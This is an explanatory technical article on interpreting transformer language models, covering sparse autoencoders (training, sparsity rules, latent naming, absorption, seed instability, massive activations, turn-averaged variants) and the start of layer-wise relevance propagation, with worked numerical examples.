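# Explaining transformer decisions with sparse autoencoders, relevance propagation and token-level readouts

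## What an explanation of a transformer's output has to account for

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models, including those in ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and gives a score to every word or word-piece that could come next. Anyone with access to the model can print out every number in that calculation, but they cannot tell from the numbers alone why one continuation scored higher than another. Interpretability research looks for such explanations, and its methods vary widely in how much they are meant to explain. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) turn a model's internal state into a list of active concepts, and relevance propagation divides the output score among the input words and the model's internal parts. Both are meant to explain the whole decision. Token-level methods have a narrower purpose, which is to express an internal state as a few words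 or score it for one concept that the researcher picked beforehand.

Developers have also had an easier source of explanations in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties this kind of oversight depends on are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model solves a problem this way, the only record of its reasoning is inside the model.

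### From text to a score

Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, introduces the *Jacobian lens* with an example in which a model from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any reasoning. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, so if the model gets from webs to eight by way of spiders, that step happens in its internal computation.

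The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length $d$ (often several thousand). That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it, which is why Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory. In the notation of a recent survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues' *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), layer $\ell$ does two additions:

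$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. An activation is the value of $h_\ell$, or of any other internal vector or unit, on a particular input.

Attention (Attn) is the part that moves information between positions. Each attention layer has multiple heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of their residual streams, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the current position's stream. The model computes its answer at the last position of the prompt, so attention has to bring useful information about webs and legs there.

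The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. The numbers produced by the nonlinear function are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as a pattern detector with a vector attached, where a better match adds more of that vector to the residual stream. MLPs often retrieve facts, such as the number of legs on a spider.

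After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the layers only add to the stream, each logit is a sum too. In a model with 30 layers and 32 heads per layer, the logit for "eight" splits into 960 contributions from heads, 30 from MLPs and 1 from the starting vector. (The split is exact only if we treat the model's rescaling of its activations as constant for the given input.) The largest contributions are not a full explanation, because the sum counts only direct contributions. An early MLP that adds something like "spider" to the stream may barely change the logit for "eight" directly, even though a later layer can't produce "eight" without it.

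### Why single neurons are hard to read

Few neurons have a meaning that fits in a sentence, which makes it hard to find "spider" by looking at them one at a time. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things with no evident connection. The post gives the example of neurons in vision models that respond to things as unrelated as poetry and dice.

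Many researchers conclude that the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across all $d$ numbers of an activation. If $\phi$ is the direction for a concept, the dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in $h$, and adding more of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. Word vectors gave an early hint of this, since subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Barez and colleagues count successful probing and steering experiments as evidence for the hypothesis, but they list enough counterexamples that they treat it as a useful approximation rather than a law. Numbers fit the hypothesis poorly. An overview of circuit research by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath,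 with researchers from several other groups, cites evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, which no single direction captures.

A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs to represent far more concepts than that. The concepts can fit if their directions only have to be nearly at right angles, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with $d$, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition.

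Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

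Because the directions overlap, an active feature also affects the readings along other features' directions. For example, suppose five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is active at strength 1. The reading along its own direction is 1, but the reading along either neighbour's is cos 72°, or about 0.31, although both neighbours are inactive. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A nonlinear step that subtracts 0.31 and sets negative values to zero removes the false readings, but it also reduces the true one to 0.69. If two features are active with one inactive feature between them, the inactive one reads 0.62 and stays positive after the subtraction, while the active ones read 0.19 each and are set to zero. Superposition therefore works well only while few features are active at once, and a tool that reads along a direction can report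 concepts that are absent and miss concepts that are present.

It is still unclear how well superposition describes large models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) takes as direct evidence the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, because the same extraction methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, are not conclusive either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rotation is enough to produce them. If two concepts lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts even though the concepts do not overlap. Explaining an output poses much the same problem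 in either case, because a concept is spread over many neurons and a method has to find its direction before it can report on it.

### Inputs, concepts and the links between them

A person who asks why the model answered "eight" may want to know any of three things. The first is which input tokens mattered, presumably "webs" and "legs" but not "the". The second is which concepts were active inside the model, which ought to include "spider". The third is how one led to another, from spinning webs to spider to eight. Existing surveys make similar distinctions. Ferrando and colleagues separate methods that locate what caused a prediction from methods that decode what an activation contains, and Lindsey and colleagues separate a model's representations from the computations it builds on them.

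The methods divide up as follows.

| Method | Which inputs mattered | Which concepts were active | How one led to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the layers | Yes | No | Partly: internal units get shares of the score, but no names |
| Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which is LRP through chosen internal units | Yes, for each chosen unit | Only if the units already have a known meaning | Partly |
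| Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes, as a long list | No |
| Attribution graph, a diagram of influences between concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one prompt |
| Token readout, such as the logit lens or Jacobian lens | No | A few, mostly those with a one-token name | No |
| Trained probe | No | One, chosen in advance | No |

People use "token-level probe" for the tools in both of the last two rows, which causes confusion. A token readout is a short ranked list of vocabulary tokens that an activation points towards, and it doesn't require choosing a concept beforehand. A trained probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to labelled examples of one concept and then runs at each token. Both belong in the comparison, with "token readout" used for the ranked list and "token-level probe" for a score on one chosen concept, whether from a classifier or a single vector of the Jacobian lens.

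Explanation methods answer different questions, and their answers are easily confused. Input attribution can show that "webs" influenced the output without showing what the model did with it. A probe that detects "spider" at the last token shows that the information is there, but not that the model used it. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a scale from a feature's presence in the activation to an explanation of the computation. A successful probe sits near the bottom. To get near the top, a researcher has to change the feature and measure what happens to the output. Ablation removes a unit or direction, while patching replaces part of an activation with a value from another input or concept. If patching in "ant" for "spider" changes the answer from eight to six, that is good evidence that the model's answer depended on the spider representation.

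### Coverage and precision

Two quantities make it possible to compare a long explanation with a short one. Coverage is the share of what drove a decision that the explanation accounts for. Precision is the share of what the explanation reports that is really present in the model and used by it. If $D$ is the set of concepts that drove the decision and $E$ is the set of items in the explanation, then

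$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|D \cap E|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap E|}{|E|}$$

Readers who know search engines or medical tests will recognise coverage as recall under another name.

Suppose that exactly ten concepts drove a model's refusal of a request. One explanation lists forty items, including nine of the ten concepts. Another lists three items, all of them among the ten.

| Explanation | Items listed | Items right | Coverage | Precision |
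|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 9 | 9/10 = 90% | 9/40 = 22.5% |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 3/10 = 30% | 3/3 = 100% |

The long explanation misses almost nothing, but more than three-quarters of its items are wrong. The items in the short one are safe to act on, but it doesn't show that seven other concepts were involved. An auditor who wants to know whether a hidden motive played any part would prefer the long list, even though it needs sorting, while an engineer about to edit the model based on a single item would prefer the short one. Reporting coverage alone is not enough, because a list of every concept the model has would score 100%.

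The 31 wrong items in the long list could be wrong for different reasons. Suppose 20 of them name concepts that were present in the model but did not affect this decision, and the other 11 name concepts that were never present and were introduced by the tool itself, for instance through interference. Checking only whether each concept was present would pass 29 of the 40 items, or 72.5%, when the true precision is 22.5%. The definition therefore requires that the model also used what the explanation reports.

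Counting concepts also gives them equal weight, though they rarely contribute equally. If the three concepts on the short list together accounted for 70% of the push towards refusal, 70% would be a fairer measure of the list's coverage than 30%. If they accounted for only 5%, 30% would overstate its coverage. A weighted measure requires an estimate of how much each concept contributed, which may depend on how the researcher measures it.

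The closest published counterparts to coverage and precision are in the evaluation framework of Barez and colleagues. Their completeness measure corresponds to coverage and is how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. Their attribution faithfulness measures whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it. This is close to precision, though it grades scores rather than counting right and wrong items. Both rely on experiments because nobody has the equivalent of the ten-concept list for a real model. Researchers have to estimate it, usually by ablation, but models often have redundant pathways to the same output. If one pathway takes over when another is removed, ablation will show little effect for a concept that drove the decision.

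## Listing the active concepts with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to look for concept directions without specifying the concepts first. Researchers train it to reconstruct each of a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, which it learns during training. If an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, a good dictionary should contain those directions. But training only optimizes for accurate reconstructions that use few entries. It doesn't test whether the entries match the model's own concepts, and many of the method's failures occur because they don't match.

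### Choosing a model, a layer and a text corpus

An SAE usually covers one location in one model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues chose a layer near the end of the network, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2. They expected such a layer to hold many concepts without being specialised for predicting the next token. Other researchers use the middle layer. The choice of layer affects which concepts the SAE can detect, because a concept that the model uses only in its middle layers may be hard to find in later ones.

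The training text matters too, because an SAE can't learn an entry for a concept that never appears in it. Most researchers use general web text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that specialised sampling of the training text gives better access to rare concepts.

The researcher then runs the model over the corpus and saves the residual stream at the chosen layer for every token. Training batches should mix tokens from many documents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues drew each batch at random from a store of about 262,000 activations and trained each SAE on a billion activations. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens.

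The last choice is the number of latents, $m$, which is normally several times the length $d$ of the residual stream. GPT-2's stream has 768 numbers, and Gerasimov and colleagues gave their SAEs 16,384 latents. The largest GPT-4 SAE had 16 million.

### Training the encoder and decoder

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one per latent. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

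$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each latent has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, and its strength depends on how well the activation matches that row. It also has a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually of length 1, which is the latent's direction in the residual stream. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero, and in the simplest version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss is

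$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where $h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error, $S(z)$ is a penalty on active latents and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Gradient descent adjusts the SAE's matrices and offsets to reduce the average loss. The language model itself doesn't change.

### An example by hand

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three numbers and its SAE has four latents. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the offsets be zero and each latent's encoder row equal its decoder column. The model produced the activation $h = (3, 2, 0.5)$ by adding "spider" at strength 3, "legs" at strength 2 and "web" at strength 0.5. The SAE keeps the two latents that best match $h$.

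| Latent | Direction | Match with $h$ | Strength kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3 |
| Legs | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2 |
| Web | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Furniture | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $3 \times (1,0,0) + 2 \times (0,1,0) = (3, 2, 0)$, which leaves an error of $(0, 0, 0.5)$. The error's squared length is 0.25, only 1.9% of the activation's 13.25. But the error contains the entire "web" component, so someone reading the list of active latents would not know that "web" had been there.

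"Furniture" matches better than "web" even though the model never added it, because its direction overlaps with the other two. This is the interference that superposition causes. If the SAE kept all four latents, the reconstruction would be $(3, 2.96, 1.78)$ and the squared error would rise about tenfold, to 2.56. A limit on the number of active latents can therefore remove false entries as well as shorten the list.

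### Five ways to keep the list short

The original SAEs used an L1 penalty, which sets $S(z)$ to the sum of the strengths. The L1 penalty works well with gradient descent, but it increases with the strength of the active latents as well as their number. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the correct strengths of 3 and 2 give a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 5, for a loss of 5.25. Lowering both strengths by 0.5 raises the squared error to 0.75 but cuts the penalty to 4, for a loss of 4.75. Training therefore settles on strengths that are too low, a problem called shrinkage.

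*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that with ReLU, an offset large enough to remove a weak false match such as "furniture" also lowers the true strengths. JumpReLU instead gives each latent a threshold, sets matches below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. A threshold of 1.8 would give exactly the strengths in the table. Training penalizes the number of active latents, called L0. This count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and training estimates one from activations close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity.

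The worked example uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it avoids shrinkage. It also lets the researcher set the length of the list directly, whereas JumpReLU requires trying several values of $\lambda$ to reach a particular length. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU with L1 at the same number of active latents. TopK's weakness is that it uses as many latents for a comma as for a technical term. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed $k$ adds noise to simple inputs and drops detail from complex ones, and they train a small extra network to choose $k$ for each input.

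BatchTopK is a simpler remedy. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch, so with 4,096 activations and $k = 32$ the SAE keeps the 131,072 largest strengths in the batch. In their tests, some activations had a single active latent and others had more than 80. To process a single input without a batch, the SAE uses a fixed threshold estimated from training. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but putting its reconstructions back into the model damaged predictions less than JumpReLU's only at $k = 16$.

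Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, address which concepts the latents learn. They still need a rule such as BatchTopK to limit how many are active. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 had to rebuild each activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the errors:

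$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m' \in \{2048,\,6144,\,14336,\,30720,\,65536\}} \lVert h - \hat h_{1:m'} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat h_{1:m'}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m'$ latents. (The full loss also has a small term that revives unused latents.) The early latents have to be general to do well, and the later ones can specialise. With 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, against 72% for plain BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. In return it did much better at preserving general concepts.

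### Naming the latents

A trained latent has a direction and a number in the dictionary, but no name. To name it, a researcher passes a large sample of text through the model and the SAE, collects the contexts where the latent is most active, and asks a language model what they have in common. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) gave Claude the top 25 contexts for each latent, with the most strongly activating tokens marked.

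Automated scoring tests how well a latent's name predicts where the latent is active. In detection scoring, a common method, a language model receives the name and a set of contexts and predicts which ones activate the latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source pipeline for naming and scoring latents, and added a score based on the effects of intervening on a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the pipeline on 540 latents for about $50, including $45 for scoring. At that rate, naming and scoring 16 million latents would cost about $1.5 million.

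A good score has to penalise names that are too broad. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, showed a judge model four contexts where a latent was active and four where it was not. They combined the share of active contexts that the name matched, $r^+$, with the share of inactive contexts that it ruled out, $r^-$:

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

Suppose someone gives a latent for spiders the name "animals". The name fits all four active contexts, but if three of the four inactive contexts are about dogs, it rules out only the fourth. The judge is right in five of eight cases (62.5%), but the score is only $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4$.

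Gao and colleagues give an example of an overly broad name that scored well. The latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the name "stop" did well under an earlier scoring method, which mostly rewarded names for covering the active contexts. They warn that this failure gets worse in larger SAEs, where latents are more specific. Top contexts encourage broad names because they don't show where the latent is inactive. They also show only the latent's strongest activations, and may reveal little about the weaker ones that a reader often sees on a new input. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a name supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. For stronger evidence, they want tests on near misses and a check that the name doesn't fit similar latents equally well.

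Even an accurate name of this kind describes when a latent is active, not what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examined latents' effects on the output by multiplying each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, which shows which tokens the latent makes more likely. In the two Gemma 2 models tested, 24% and 26% of latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of one word, though these percentages depend on the cut-offs used. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing these latents changed the logit of the latent's main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of matched size. Some of the remaining latents may have effects that no list of tokens would show, such as changing which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to.

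### Reading a new input

To explain a new output, the researcher runs the prompt through the model, applies the encoder at each position and looks up the names of the active latents. On the question about the animal that spins webs, a good SAE might have a "spider" latent active at "webs", at the last token, or at both. With 64 active latents per token, a 20-token question produces a list of 1,280 entries, and the same latent can appear many times.

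Researchers usually rank the active latents in a single list. They can add up each latent's strength over all the tokens, which favours latents that stay active, or take its highest strength, which favours latents that respond to a particular word. They can also rank latents by how much worse the model's predictions get when they set each one to zero. This ranking may differ from one based on strength, because a strongly active latent doesn't necessarily affect the answer. A trained probe is a more direct way to look for a single known concept, but an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

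### Dead, split and absorbed latents

A latent is dead if it has stopped activating, which researchers check by counting its activations over a long stretch of text. Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died, which wasted computation and made reconstruction much worse. They reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE by initializing each encoder row to match its decoder column and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. The problem can return at high sparsity. On synthetic data with about 15 active latents per input, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka ones, even with the extra loss. Many of these latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely for the test to detect.

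Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. A latent for punctuation may become separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each has a clear name, but "punctuation" is no longer on the list, even if the model uses it as a single concept. To detect splitting, *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from the most useful latent alone, then from the best two, and so on. Adding a second latent hardly changed accuracy for the letter N but raised it sharply for L, so the concept of starting with L was spread over at least two latents.

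In absorption, the general latent remains but is inactive on some inputs it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, the SAE had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000, it had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and the general latent was no longer active on those names. The sparsity rule encourages this because, if the direction of the "Lily" latent already includes "female", the SAE can reconstruct the activation just as well with one active latent as with two.

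Absorption can be detected by training a classifier on the raw activations, which still contain the general concept, and looking for cases where the classifier detects the concept but the general latent is inactive. Low reconstruction error and good latent names would not reveal this gap. On first letters in Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents on average, BatchTopK had an absorption rate of 0.49 and the Matryoshka SAE had 0.05. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. These results strongly favor Matryoshka training when a reader wants to draw conclusions from what is missing from the list, because with a standard SAE, a missing "animal" latent may only mean that "spider" absorbed it.

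### Dependence on the random seed

SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 latents that differed only in random seed. On one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

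Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for each latent by training 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. "Stable" latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%. They also compared different sparsity rules:

| Sparsity rule | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
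|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older L1 penalty gives the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. Longer training improves stability only up to a point; with TopK, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the Matryoshka design doesn't guarantee the same latents in every run either.

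The unstable latents generally mattered less. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower activity. Their automatic names mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, against 11.3% for stable latents. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. Similarly, any two directions at an angle to each other are enough to describe a plane, and each run may settle on a different pair. A high name score isn't evidence that a latent is stable, since SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could also score highly. To check stability, one can train a second SAE with another seed and see whether the latents in the explanation turn up again.

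### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) reported a case where the least reproducible latents looked the most important. Many transformers produce extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at certain tokens, often the first. These massive activations draw attention towards those tokens, and the model depends on them. They also dominate the variance in activations. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

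They tested ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. For each they trained TopK SAEs on five million tokens from Wikipedia, by default with five seeds, 64 active latents and four latents per dimension of the residual stream. They ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's prediction loss, and checked whether the top 50 recurred in SAEs with other seeds, using the same 0.7 threshold as Gerasimov and colleagues. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, whereas picking 50 latents at random would have left only 19 to 27 unmatched. But in the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 accounted for 70% and 78% of the variance, 92% and 87% of the top latents recurred.

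This happens because an SAE can represent PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose PC1 points along the first axis and an activation is $(10, 0)$. One latent along the axis can reconstruct it at strength 10. Two latents at 45 degrees on either side of the axis can also reconstruct it, by contributing $(5, 5)$ and $(5, -5)$. TopK favors neither option as long as both fit within $k$, so different seeds can produce different sets of latents. If a researcher removes one of the pair, the other's sideways contribution of 5 no longer cancels out, and the model receives a distorted activation. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage. The latents therefore ranked highly largely because removing them left other latents' sideways contributions uncancelled.

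An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its strength of 10 is less than the pair's total of about 14.1. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on strengths to TopK in GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

Massive activations also inflate the standard measure of reconstruction. If PC1 holds 99% of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly, the SAE can miss a third of everything else and still explain 99.67% of the total. In general, when the error along PC1 is negligible,

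$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside PC1}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 part of each activation before training and add it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top-50 latents recurred without this change, and 73% to 99.5% recurred with it. The change also reduced the reconstruction error outside PC1 in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. For an existing SAE, excluding latents that point partly along PC1 from the ranking works about as well, but it doesn't improve the reconstruction. The top latents became easier to name in five of the eight models tested. In Pythia-1.4B, one judge's score for the names rose from 0.551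 to 0.732, where 0.5 is chance. The scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The remedy doesn't make the whole dictionary reproducible, since only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred with or without it. It also isn't always necessary. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 held only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top latents recurred without the remedy. Anyone using an SAE to rank causes should therefore first measure PC1's share of the variance at the chosen layer, and report the reconstruction error outside PC1.

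### Ideas that span a passage

All the SAEs so far read one token at a time, but many things people want to know about a response, such as its tone or whether it is wrong, are properties of the whole response. A 500-token answer with 128 active latents per token gives 64,000 entries, many of them about individual words or syntax. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call such latents "boring" for safety purposes in *Circuits Updates*, a shorter account of their work.

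Their alternative is to average the residual stream over one turn of a conversation and train an ordinary SAE on the averages:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} h_t$$

Here $T$ is the set of token positions in the turn. Averaging mostly cancels details that change from word to word and keeps a topic or style that persists. The 500-token answer now gives about 128 entries. Der and colleagues trained a turn-averaged SAE and a per-token SAE on chats with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each with 32,768 latents. In one example, the model's answer gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the correct number is 88. The top per-token latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged list included a latent for wrong answers to puzzles about excluded digits.

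That example was hand-picked, so the comparison on 2,000 unseen turns is better evidence. A judge model saw a structured summary of each turn and chose which of two lists of latents described it more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time over a per-token list ranked by highest strength. The per-token list was better for telling turns apart. Given ten texts, the judge matched the per-token list to the right one 95.0% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the turn-averaged list. The first measure, which the researchers call coverage, shows how fully a list describes the text, not what drove the model's answer.

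Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary documents, comparing three designs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average activation of a chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of the neighbouring chunk, which should favour subject matter over wording. Joint-Chunk does both. They trained all three on a billion tokens with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, alongside two per-token SAEs: a BatchTopK SAE and a "temporal" one that encourages adjacent tokens to share latents.

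In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each SAE, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK latents. Another test measured how well the SAEs detected backtracking, where a passage abandons one plan and tries another. When cue words such as "wait" were removed but the change of plan was kept, a Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the passages, while the per-token SAEs detected under 5%. The temporal SAE did best on the original reasoning passages, which included the cue words, so per-token latents may have relied largely on those words. Cross-Chunk was best at matching chunks from the same document that shared few words. The correct match was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE.

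Averaging hides where in the passage a concept was active, which is a serious loss when explaining why the model chose a particular token, because the model computes that choice at a single position. The turn-averaged SAE can't replace a per-token one for this purpose. When Der and colleagues used it on individual tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been closer. They also trained a nested SAE in which half the latents reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. It reconstructed both almost as well as the specialised SAEs, but its descriptions of whole turns were less complete, and even its better list won only 31.5% of the judge's comparisons.

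## Tracing an output back to input tokens with relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shows which words of the prompt an output depended on, whereas an SAE only lists the concepts active inside the model. LRP starts from the score the model gave to an output and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of each layer until it reaches the input tokens. The share that a token or unit receives is its relevance. LRP's developers introduced it in 2015 and used it on image classifiers. Transformers contain several operations that the original rules for dividing the score handle badly, and researchers still disagree about how to fix the rules.

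### Running the method

The researcher first chooses the score to explain. For the question about the animal that spins webs, this could be the logit for "eight", or the logit for "eight" minus the logit for "six". The researcher then runs the model on the prompt and saves the activations. Relevance starts at the chosen score and moves back through the model one operation at a time, and a rule for each operation divides its relevance among its inputs. At the end, every token has a relevance value for each of the $d$ numbers in its starting vector. Adding these gives one value per token, which people usually show as a heatmap over the text, with red for positive relevance and blue for negative.

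If the answer is several tokens long, the researcher can make a heatmap for each token and add them up, as *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) did for the language model Mixtral 8x7B. The whole procedure takes about one forward and one backward pass, while removing the input tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each. But LRP needs far more memory. For a 70-billion-parameter model reading 4,096 tokens, it needed more than a machine with four 40 GB graphics processors had.

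### The rules for a linear layer

LRP aims to keep the total relevance the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = f(x)$$

This is the conservation rule, where $f(x)$ is the chosen score and layer 0 holds the input tokens. It puts the heatmap in the same units as the score, so a reader can say that a token added 3 to a logit of 6.

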